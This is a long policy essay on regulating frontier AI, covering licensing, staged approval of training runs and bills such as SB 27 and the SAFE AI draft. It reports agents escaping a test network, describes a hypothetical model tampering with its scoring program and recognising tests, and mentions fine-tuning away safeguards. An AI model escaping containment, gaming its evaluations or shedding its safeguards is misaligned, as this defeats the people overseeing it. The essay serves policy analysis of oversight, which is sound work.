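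Customers fine-tune models too, sometimes to remove the safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's open models for less than $200. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a separate covered model only if the customer spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, so a developer in Meta's position would have stayed responsible for taking reasonable care. The product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute uses foreseeability instead. The developer remains the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably", and a change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable" does not count. This rule is better because the cost of a change is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

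An AI agent might spend a year writing code inside the company that built it. Under the June draft, this work would probably count as development because it comes before deployment, and it would remain development for as long as the company didn't release the model. The AI LEAD Act would make the same company a deployer from the day it put the agent to work. The SAFE AI draft avoids the problem by requiring tests before both internal and external deployment, but those tests would not cover training, which is when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. A safer rule would apply the duties as soon as a model can run commands on a computer, whatever the company calls the activity.

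Once a developer has published a model's weights, a law on use has to apply to everyone who downloads a copy. The June draft treated judging a model fit for deployment as part of development, so a state could have punished a resident who misused the model but could not have set special conditions on its release.

Strict conditions on release make it harder for researchers to get the open weights they need to study how models work, and for small companies to adapt models without paying a large developer. Blocking a model also prevents very little harm if an equally capable one is already available. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. The developer of the first such model should have to test it thoroughly before publishing it, because strangers will run it without monitoring by OpenAI or anyone else. But American law has little power over a company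 that trains and publishes a model abroad. Once Americans have downloaded that model, only rules on its use and better defenses for the computers it might attack can protect people from it.

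## Licences for developers and models

Most of the duties described so far let the developer decide whether to release a model. Under a licensing law, the developer must get the government's permission first.

A licensing requirement and a power to block models differ most when the regulator does nothing. If officials are short of staff or fail to notice a danger, a model they only have the power to block goes on sale, whereas one that needs a licence stays in the laboratory. All three leading federal bills include a power to block, but Hashim and colleagues describe only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime.

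American drug law once had a weaker rule than mandatory approval. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60-day period. The drug was still not on sale in the United States when doctors in Europe linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962, Congress changed the law so that companies had to wait for approval.

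The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in a blueprint for a federal AI law. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

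### What a licence involves

To release an agent that writes and runs software, for example, a developer would send the regulator a description of the model and its training, its test results, and plans for protecting the weights and handling problems after release.

*A Federal AI Authority*, a page by Poulos from a campaign for a Massachusetts seat in Congress, proposes putting the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to submit a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The burden of proof will decide many applications, because evidence about a new model is usually inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence leads to release if the regulator has to prove danger, but to more testing or a refusal if the developer has to prove safety.

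The regulator also needs a standard for what counts as safe enough. The FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit test would be a poor one because two careful officials could read the same application and reach opposite conclusions.

Besides approving or refusing, officials under Poulos's plan could attach conditions or require the developer to release the model in steps. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) suggests conditions such as training the model in a secure facility, testing it at regular intervals during training, and monitoring its inputs and outputs after release. Monitoring matters because some dangerous abilities will probably be discovered only once many people are using the model.

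A licence normally lasts for a fixed time. American nuclear reactors get 40 years, and the owner can then apply to renew. For an AI model, changes matter more than age, because a developer may update it every few weeks. Requiring a new licence for each update would take up most of the regulator's time, but if no update needed one, the licence would soon be out of date. The FDA has a sensible compromise for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan that specifies what it may change and how it will test each change. Any change outside the plan needs a new application.

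Revocation and appeals would follow general American administrative law unless Congress wrote special rules. Before revoking a licence, an agency normally has to give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, but it can act at once if public safety requires it. A developer that loses can sue, and judges would decide whether the decision was arbitrary by checking the regulator's reasoning, without running the tests again.

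### Licensing the company or the model

AI law could license developers and models separately, just as an airline needs a certificate to operate and a manufacturer needs another for an aircraft's design. A company licence would cover practices that change little between models, such as security, isolating test systems and reporting incidents. A model licence would cover the abilities and safeguards of one model.

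Company licences protect better against accidents inside a laboratory than licences for releasing models. OpenAI would not have needed a release licence for the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but a company licence could have required OpenAI to keep the agents off the internet. The law also needs model licences for public release, because a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

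Smith describes a combined approach in which a developer needs a licence only to deploy a model but must show that it trained the model safely. This saves paperwork, but the regulator finds out about bad security only after training, when thieves may already have stolen the weights and refusing the licence won't recover them.

Revoking a company's licence is so drastic that the threat may not be believable. If thousands of hospitals and banks depend on a developer's models, a regulator will hesitate to shut those models down over late incident reports. The law should therefore include smaller penalties, such as barring the company from releasing new models while its old ones stay in service.

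### From Scherer's agency to the MONITOR Act

In 2016, Scherer proposed a voluntary scheme in which an agency would certify AI systems and certified systems would carry lighter liability. The agency would aim to ensure that AI is safe, secure, controllable by humans and aligned with human interests. Applicants would have to submit their complete source code, describe the environments in which they had tested the system, and report how it performed. Scherer also proposed exempting research in controlled settings, so that developers could do the testing that certification required.

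A regulator would learn much less from source code now. The code that runs a language model can be quite short, and the model's behavior depends almost entirely on weights that nobody can read as instructions.

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that an agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke the licence. Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, while Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules on particular uses of AI.

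The subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a one-page framework that September. According to Blumenthal's office, companies would register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers. This is essentially a company licence, because the conditions concern the developer's programs and the framework does not mention approving individual models.

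In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them employees of leading AI companies, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They considered licences for training and for deployment, and treated licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, alongside a supervisor with powers to investigate and fine. They also wanted a process for setting those standards, which a licensing body needs before it can make decisions.

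Advocacy groups then turned the idea into more detailed plans. In April 2024 the Washington-based Center for AI Policy published a model bill that sorted AI systems by level of concern and required permits for the most concerning ones. Makers of narrow tools, such as weather forecasting systems, could skip most of the requirements by filing a short form. The London-based campaign group ControlAI proposed separate licences for computing facilities, training runs and applications in *A Narrow Path* (2024). In 2025 it was briefing British politicians on the need for binding rules.

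Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe the bill, independent verification organisations would assess models before the regulator approved their release. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies.

In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere. Schiff argued that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and this had failed.

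The bill would change less than it appears to, because the Trump administration already approves releases without a statute. The Center for American Progress traces this practice to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer. A statute would at least make the rules public. But a release licence does not cover internal use, and a licence based on outside assessors' work can be no better than the assessors. The SAFE AI draft is stronger on both points.

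### What other regulators can measure

Supporters of licensing often point out that governments already approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) calls this "approval regulation", in which a company cannot market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments. Salvador thinks the approach has worked for medicines and aircraft and would extend it to the largest AI projects. But Salvador also says that the main difficulties include making the experiments reliable and deciding what a model must show before release.

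| Product | What the regulator can measure | Why the result applies to real use |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | How often parts fail | Parts wear out in known ways, and well-designed backups rarely fail together |
| Medicines | An outcome chosen in advance, such as survival, in patients who take the drug and patients who don't | Other patients' bodies work in much the same way |
| Nuclear reactors | The estimated yearly chance of damage to the core | The design is fixed, and inspectors work at the site |
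| Frontier AI models | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities and conduct | Often it may not, because users try new things and a model may recognize a test |

**Aircraft.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test for that directly, because if a system runs for *n* hours without failing, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that its hourly failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A test would need three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers calculate the rate instead. If three independent backups each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if all three fail in the same hour, the chance of losing it in any given hour is (1/1,000)^3, or one in a billion.

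A developer might use three copies of one AI model to check each other's work, but the copies have the same weights and will often make the same mistake. If each copy fails one time in 1,000 and they always fail together, the chance that all three fail is still one in 1,000. It would be one in a billion if their failures were independent.

Ordinary software has this problem too. In a 1993 paper written at NASA, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing could not establish such low failure rates for software. The FAA therefore relies heavily on how a company writes its flight software. The company must trace the code to written requirements and show that its tests exercise the code thoroughly. An AI developer cannot trace a model's weights to requirements, but a regulator could still inspect how the developer trains and contains its models.

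**Medicines.** A drug company chooses an endpoint, such as the number of patients alive after five years, and assigns patients at random to the drug or to a comparison group. If more patients survive on the drug, and the difference is too large to be luck, the FDA has good evidence that the drug works. A trial can also show how large the risk of side effects is likely to be at most. If none of 3,000 patients dies from the drug, the true death rate is probably below one in 1,000.

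The most important question about a frontier model is whether it will cause a catastrophe, but a regulator cannot test this with a randomised trial. The regulator has to measure something else, such as how much the model helps a novice with one step in making a weapon, and then guess how the result relates to the real danger. Some users will also spend weeks looking for a way around a model's safeguards, whereas patients don't try to make a drug more harmful.

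**Nuclear reactors.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one severe core accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Like aircraft engineers, its analysts start from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, then work out which combinations of failures would damage the core. Nuclear power is the closest of these industries to AI in one respect, because regulators had to license reactors before they had much experience of accidents. But they knew from physics roughly what could go wrong, and there is no comparable theory for predicting what a new AI model will do.

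### Protection for the companies already at the top

The most common political objection to licences is that they protect established companies. *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, warned that Congress was heading for regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

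The cost of applying could have this effect even without corruption. A $20 million application would add 2 per cent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, and 20 per cent to the cost of one that took $100 million. A high threshold for licences avoids much of this problem. The low threshold argued for earlier was for notice and a basic test, which are cheap.

From 1938 to 1978, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided who could fly which routes, and it let no new company join the major airlines. It could refuse an applicant because it thought the public didn't need another airline. The FAA still licenses airlines for safety, but many new ones have started since Congress ended the Board's control over routes. An AI statute should therefore let the regulator consider safety and forbid it to consider whether the market needs another model.

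AI companies' views don't fit the theory very well. Altman asked one Senate committee for licences in 2023 but told another in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In September 2026, Schiff wrote that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Support for regulation also comes from groups with nothing to gain from a monopoly. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen signed ARI's September letter, which asked for binding standards set by the government on the grounds that technology companies could not be trusted to write their own.

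Companies could still capture the regulator later, when it needs staff who understand the models and most people with that knowledge have worked for the companies or hope to. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules. Such rules help, but if they are too strict, the regulator will struggle to hire anyone who knows the subject.

A president could also capture the regulator. Officials who decide whether a company can sell its main product might use that power to punish a company whose models criticize the government. All three federal bills would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. Poulos would create a separate commission whose members the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But since 2020 the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials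 in this way, so Poulos proposes, as a fallback, dedicated funding, staggered terms, binding standards for decisions and a parallel set of state regulators. The state regulators are probably the most reliable of these safeguards, because a president cannot dismiss them.

### Delay and expertise

Drug reviews usually take the FDA ten months or more, by which time a frontier model might be out of date. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits over a year before a better one replaced it. If a review takes up the first three months of that year, the public loses $50 billion. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster and the review halves that chance, the review saves an expected $50 billion, just enough to break even.

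That calculation overstates the cost of licensing, because customers would still have the previous model during the review. If the new model adds only $20 billion a year to the value they already get, a three-month delay costs $5 billion, and the review is well worth it. Delay would do more harm if the new model could protect people from an immediate danger, such as a wave of cyberattacks. A regulator should be able to approve such uses early, for a limited group.

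Officials also have a reason to be slow. If they approve a model that kills people, everyone will know who signed the approval, but few people will notice the benefits lost while a safe model waits. A deadline would give them a reason to decide sooner. If the regulator misses it, the developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision. This is safer than letting the developer release the model without one, as the blueprint for CAISI would have done.

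Setting up the system also takes time. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, training a model to a given level of capability would by then take about one-fifteenth as much compute.

Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in a regulator and warns that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities. Smith sees a case for the Commerce Department as the regulator, because it has experience with controls on chip exports, and for the Department of Energy, because it has the national laboratories, large computers and long experience handling nuclear secrets. The regulator would also need enough computing power of its own to run experiments.

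Money would help with much of this. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and typical review times fell by roughly half within a decade. AI developers could easily afford similar fees. A regulator that depends on fees may become too eager to please the companies that pay them, so Congress should make the fee the same whether the regulator grants or refuses a licence.

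Relying on the applicant's own experts is cheaper but much riskier. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX. Flight control software that Boeing had added contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing far more than a careful review of the software would have.

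### Licensing without a settled test

Licensing tests can help even if none can establish that a model is safe, though a licence may do harm if the public trusts it too much. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 20 per cent of the safe ones. Four dangerous models and 72 safe ones will pass. The share of dangerous models among those released falls from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, but 18 safe models are held back.

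Most of this benefit disappears if developers can keep retaking the test. With three independent attempts, a dangerous model has a 78 per cent chance of passing at least once. Almost every safe model will pass too, so about 8 per cent of the released models will be dangerous, which is hardly better than with no test. Real attempts aren't independent, but a developer that adjusts its model between attempts to pass the test could get a dangerous model through even more often. The regulator should therefore count every attempt and change the test each time. American law deals with a similar problem in medicine by making companies register most clinical trials and report the results, so that they can't hide the ones that went badly.

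The danger of false confidence is greatest if a licence also reduces liability, as under Scherer's plan. Scherer proposed the reduction when the risks looked distant, to attract companies to a voluntary scheme. A compulsory licence needs no such incentive, so developers should keep full liability.

Regulators could also start by licensing companies based on what inspectors can already check. An inspector can find out whether a company has protected its model weights, whether its test systems connect to the internet and whether anyone is watching the agents. This kind of licence would be useful now, while licences for models will become more useful as tests of those models improve.

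### Speech, research and the First Amendment

If releasing an AI model counts as speech, a law that requires a licence to release one would be hard to defend in US courts. The courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires official permission before someone can speak, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would harm national security.

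The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s, the government required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get an export licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, because the code expressed ideas to other programmers and officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence. But the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court reasoned that the ban was aimed at what the program did.

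Frontier models look more like the DVD program. People cannot read a model's weights to learn its developer's ideas, and a law against releasing a model that can break into power stations is meant to prevent the break-ins. Courts usually uphold such a rule if it serves an important purpose and restricts no more speech than it needs to. A developer would answer that the model's words are speech and that the developer trained it to express certain values. That argument would be very strong if the regulator refused a licence because of the political opinions a model expressed, but much weaker if the refusal was based on the model's skill with pathogens.

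A licensing law with a valid purpose may still be struck down if its procedure is badly designed. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required a state board to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that a censor must act quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal and prove its case there. A strong AI licence does nearly the opposite, since the developer has to prove safety and wait. Congress could limit the risk with short deadlines, fast court review and published standards. The present unofficial system would do badly on published standards. Conner (2026) pointed out in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that the administration had not released its framework and that it was unclear which models it covered.

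Research is harder to classify. Scientists have a strong right to publish their ideas, but courts have not recognized a general right to perform any experiment, and laws already restrict work with dangerous pathogens and nuclear material. Requiring a permit for a huge training job would probably count as a limit on conduct, while requiring one to publish a paper about how to train the model would limit speech. In 1979, a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

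Open weights fall between these cases because they are both a publication and a working tool. A university group that posted its model with a paper would have a stronger free-speech claim than a company selling access to a secret model. But nobody could recall the group's model once it was posted, so the licence would matter most in the case where a court is most likely to strike it down.

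## Approval in stages, from training plan to release

By the time a developer applies for a licence to release a model, thieves may have stolen the weights, and the company may have used the model internally for months. Regulators would have to decide on a licence to start training before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Some proposals therefore replace a single decision with several, each permitting only the next step.

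Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's ability to predict text. They are much worse at predicting when a model will gain a particular ability, such as finding a flaw in a power station's software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that people often discover an ability only after training, or even after release.

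Approval in stages can also save money. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and turns out to be too dangerous to release. If the regulator finds this out only after training, the company loses the whole $2 billion and will fight the refusal. A test halfway through training limits the loss to about $1 billion, and a problem in the training plan costs almost nothing to fix.

Staged approval also narrows each decision. Halfway through training, officials only have to decide whether the company can safely keep training the model in a guarded data center for another two months. They don't have to consider what millions of people might do with it until the company seeks to release it.

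### From notice to approval

Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and published online in 2025, describes how a government could gradually build a system of staged approval. The system would cover training runs above a compute threshold, then usually 10^26 operations.

In the first step, a company notifies the government before starting a large training run. The EU similarly requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 operations. President Biden ordered American developers to report large runs in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order, so Congress would have to recreate even this step.

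The next step is a risk assessment before training. The company would submit evidence about the abilities and risks it expects, its security, and its plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on the plan or do the assessment themselves. Belfield thinks this would add little work, because companies already plan and check training runs of this size carefully.

In time, regulators could use the assessment to decide whether a training run goes ahead. Some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches already need regulators' approval in advance, and an experiment does not go ahead if regulators doubt that the risks are low enough. Belfield suggests that the same rule could apply to training runs.

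Approving a training plan does little good if someone can steal the resulting model, so security rules would become stricter at the same time. The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for AI companies. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protecting against a hostile state requires the top levels, and companies might need help from intelligence agencies to reach them.

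In the last stage, before release, independent testers would examine the finished model, and the regulator could authorise it or demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield also suggests tests during training to find problems earlier. A model below the compute threshold would skip the steps before training but would still need tests before release.

A government could get companies to take part by letting only those that accept the rules accumulate the huge numbers of advanced chips needed for a frontier training run. This would be a stronger incentive than most fines, since a company without the chips cannot compete.

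The plan assumes that progress will keep requiring more computing power, so only a few companies will train the leading models, in huge data centers, once or twice a year. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. If they became six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train in September 2024 would take less than 2 × 10^24 now.

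### A safety case in three parts

The company could make its argument for each step in a safety case, as operators of nuclear power plants already do. A safety case contains a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each point in the argument. For example, a developer might want to run an agent on 100,000 hacking exercises inside an isolated network:

- **Claim:** During the exercises, the agent will not reach any computer outside the network.
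- **Argument:** The agent could get out only through a network connection, or through a member of staff who copies out something it wrote. The developer has cut every connection, and staff copy out nothing but scores.
- **Evidence:** A map of the network, a report by outside hackers who tried for two weeks to get out and failed, and records of 300 trial exercises in which a single agent never escaped.

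An assessor should look for gaps in the argument before checking the evidence. If there is a third way out, evidence about the other two can't show that the system is contained. OpenAI's agents found such a route in 2026, when they reached the internet through a shared service for installing software. If OpenAI had been required to list every route in writing, it might have noticed this one, though it might also have missed it. A checklist covering only whether the company had isolated its test network would have been even less likely to reveal the problem.

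The 300 trials are also weaker evidence than they look. By the rule that aircraft engineers use, they give 95 per cent confidence only that the agent escapes in fewer than about 1 in 100 exercises, which would still allow up to about 1,000 escapes in 100,000. Testing one agent also reveals little about what hundreds of agents might do if they can leave each other notes.

Two competent assessors may still disagree about whether a safety case is good enough. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares several ways to slow AI development, including one that would reward companies for keeping risk low. This would give companies reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient, and to advance when they had a strong safety case. The AI Futures Project thinks this approach would be ideal if it were run well. But because risk assessment is subjective,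 the approach would be more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

Of the three leading federal bills, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act comes closest to staged approval. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the draft text on 2 December. The details may change. Beyer said in the release from Jacobs's office that the sponsors were still seeking advice from experts and working with congressional committees.

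According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would have government evaluators test a company's models before internal use and again before release. The models would have to meet government safety standards, whereas the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal ones. The SAFE AI sponsors also promise civil penalties for violations.

These approvals will be only as good as the standards, which the government has yet to write. If the standards omit a danger, the burden falls on the government, because the model may go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary decides to block it. Maloy, by contrast, seems to put the burden of proof on developers when he says that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

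The test before internal use may be the more important of the two. A developer can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, and a model that no outsider has examined may then help to build its successor.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) define recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor on its own. They report that some people expect this as soon as the summer of 2027. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), already described early signs of recursive self-improvement. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act added self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

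Staged approval works only if people have time to examine one model before the next arrives. This is one reason for "pacing", which Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* defines as intentionally slowing AI development. The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

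**Human oversight.** CAISI might order a company to have a person approve every training experiment. Suppose AI agents propose 10,000 experiments a day and 50 researchers review them. Each researcher gets 200, which leaves 2.4 minutes per experiment in an eight-hour day. The researchers would approve many experiments they did not understand.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) starts from a 2024 warning by international scientists, who proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper notes that nobody has settled what makes such approval meaningful. It recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over the work. CAISI could make this more concrete by limiting how many experiments one person may approve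 in a day, although this would slow research.

**Inputs.** Computing power is the easiest input to measure. A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, SB 27, would cap the share of a developer's computing power that can be used for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

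Under a percentage cap, a developer that doubles its computing can also double its research. SB 27 may address this weakness. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the bill could also lead to speed limits on capabilities and even absolute limits, which the government would adjust over time. Mowshowitz endorses the bill because the situation is urgent, but a year earlier would have worried that the government would implement it badly or too aggressively.

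**Growth in capabilities.** A speed limit needs a speedometer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to track progress. A base model is one that has finished pre-training but not the later stages. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text. If it gives the correct words in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

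(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model has a perplexity of 8 if it gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, and 7 if it gives each a probability of one in seven. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so CAISI could limit how far it may fall in a year. Developers would have to measure it on the same text and keep that text out of the training data. But perplexity doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pre-training, which can be a great deal, so CAISI would also need tests of finished models.

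In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the data scientist Ben Lorica (2026) is skeptical of attempts to restrict self-improvement. He asks whether a ban would apply to a coding agent that improves a company's training software, or to one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Legislators would have to answer these questions if they banned "self-improvement". The SAFE AI draft mostly avoids them, because a limit on computing or on the growth of capabilities applies whether people or agents did the research. They are more of a problem for the draft's oversight rule, since CAISI would have to specify which work people must oversee.

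Lorica thinks it is more practical, at least in principle, to require companies to evaluate a model before using it to develop its successor. This is similar to the draft's internal gate. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model was safe enough. Under the draft, the government would do both, but it would still have to find good criteria.

### One model through every gate

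Suppose a company plans to train an AI agent called Heron, using 3 × 10^26 operations over about four months. The table combines Belfield's gates with the internal gate in the SAFE AI draft.

| Gate | Evidence available | What would stop Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The planned computing, location and start date | Nothing, if the notice is accurate |
| Approval to train | Tests of the company's previous model, forecasts from small trial runs, and a security inspection | Security too weak for the abilities that Heron might have |
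| Halfway through training | Tests of a saved copy | Abilities beyond the forecast |
| Before internal use | Tests of the finished model in an isolated network, and a safety case for containing it | Attempts to escape or to interfere with monitoring |
| Before release | Records of internal use, and outside attempts to defeat the safeguards | Dangerous help that testers can still obtain |
| After release | Incident reports and customers' experience | A newly discovered danger, or an update outside the approved plan |

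The regulator has the least evidence when it decides whether to approve training, because the company can offer only a forecast. Small trial runs suggest that Heron will complete between 20 and 35 per cent of a set of difficult hacking tasks. The regulator can't check this yet, so it approves the run on condition that the company's security would be adequate for a model that completed 35 per cent, and that training pauses if a test result is higher. The company could avoid a pause by forecasting a range of 0 to 90 per cent, but it would then have to pay for security adequate for a model that completed 90 per cent.

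Halfway through, a saved copy of Heron completes 40 per cent of the tasks. Nobody has to decide whether 40 per cent is catastrophic, because the result is above the limit and the pause is automatic. The company spends three weeks improving its security and then resumes. (A half-trained model usually has not yet learned to carry out long tasks, so a simple test could underrate it. The testers should first give the copy a short course of the later training.)

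Before internal use, testers give the finished model 500 programming tasks. In two of them, it tries to alter the program that scores its work. The regulator lets staff use Heron for code that a person reviews, but not for experiments on its successor until the company has dealt with the problem.

Before release, outside testers take four days to get around Heron's safeguards and obtain useful instructions for growing a pathogen. The company adds filters, and the testers' second attempt fails. Heron is released several weeks late. If the only test had been the one before release, the company would have finished training Heron with inadequate security and might already have been using it to build its successor.

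Extra gates also stop more safe models. Suppose the test at each gate catches 60 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 20 per cent of safe ones. If the tests err independently, three of them catch 94 per cent of the dangerous models (1 − 0.4³) but also stop 49 per cent of the safe ones (1 − 0.8³). Stopping that many safe models may be acceptable if a failed test leads to a few weeks of further checks, but not if it ends the project. The errors may also not be independent. A model that can recognize one test and behave well in it can probably do the same in all three, in which case the later gates add very little.

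### Training without clear stages

Heron's training had a beginning and an end. A company might instead keep training the same model indefinitely and release the newest version every week. A rule that applied "before training" or "after training" would then be very hard to enforce.

One fix is to schedule reviews by the amount of training compute used. For example, a model could need a new review whenever its total training compute had grown by 25 per cent since the last one. A model last reviewed at 10^26 operations would face its next review at 1.25 × 10^26, and would go through three reviews before its total doubled. A large jump in test scores should also trigger a review, because a better algorithm can improve a model without much more compute.

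SB 27 would instead limit how a very large developer could use a frontier model for a set period after the last change to its weights. Lifland and colleagues explain that the developer could train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security during that period, but could not use it internally to automate frontier research. If the period were 30 days, a model updated weekly would never become eligible for that use. The company would have to leave a copy unchanged for the full 30 days, which would also give testers a fixed version to evaluate.

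However, repairing a safety flaw also changes the weights and restarts the clock, so a company in a hurry might put off the repair. The regulator could exempt urgent repairs, as long as it checked that they did not also make the model more capable.

### Splitting a run to stay below the threshold

A developer could try to avoid the gates by dividing its training into smaller runs. The July FRONTIER text counts all the training of one model together, so pausing a run and resuming it later would not work. But the developer could train three separate models, one each for programming, biology and persuasion, using 8 × 10^25 operations per model, and sell them as one product that sends each question to the right model. Training the product would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 operations in total, although no single model would have crossed the threshold. The law should also count the total for models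 that a developer trains to work together.

A developer could also hide a training run. Belfield suggests giving auditors of the largest data centers anonymized reports of how the chips are being used. Under one proposal, auditors would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run. If 5 per cent of the chips were working on a hidden run and auditors challenged 100 chips at random, the chance of missing the run would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

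The auditors would learn only whether a chip was busy, which protects the company's secrets. But a company could then disguise training as work for customers, so inspectors would sometimes need to compare the reports with sales records. The audits would not cover smaller data centers, and a developer could spread a training run across many of these, though this usually makes training slower and more expensive.

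### When development overtakes the gates

Staged approval may be too slow. Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, companies could use new models internally without the required tests until September 2028, more than a year after the earliest dates people give for recursive self-improvement.

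One reason for some delay is that the government needs tests and standards before a model can pass or fail them. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that the main duties in OpenAI's blueprint depend on methods nobody has developed, and the same objection applies to the SAFE AI draft.

Within a few months, Congress could require developers to give notice of large training runs and to adopt the security measures that inspectors can already check, then add model tests as they become ready. SB 27's limits would begin on 1 April 2027, less than four months after the bill's introduction, partly because a regulator can enforce a cap on computing without knowing how to test a model. More funding would also speed up the process. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and having it write guidelines for managing rapid improvements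 in capabilities.

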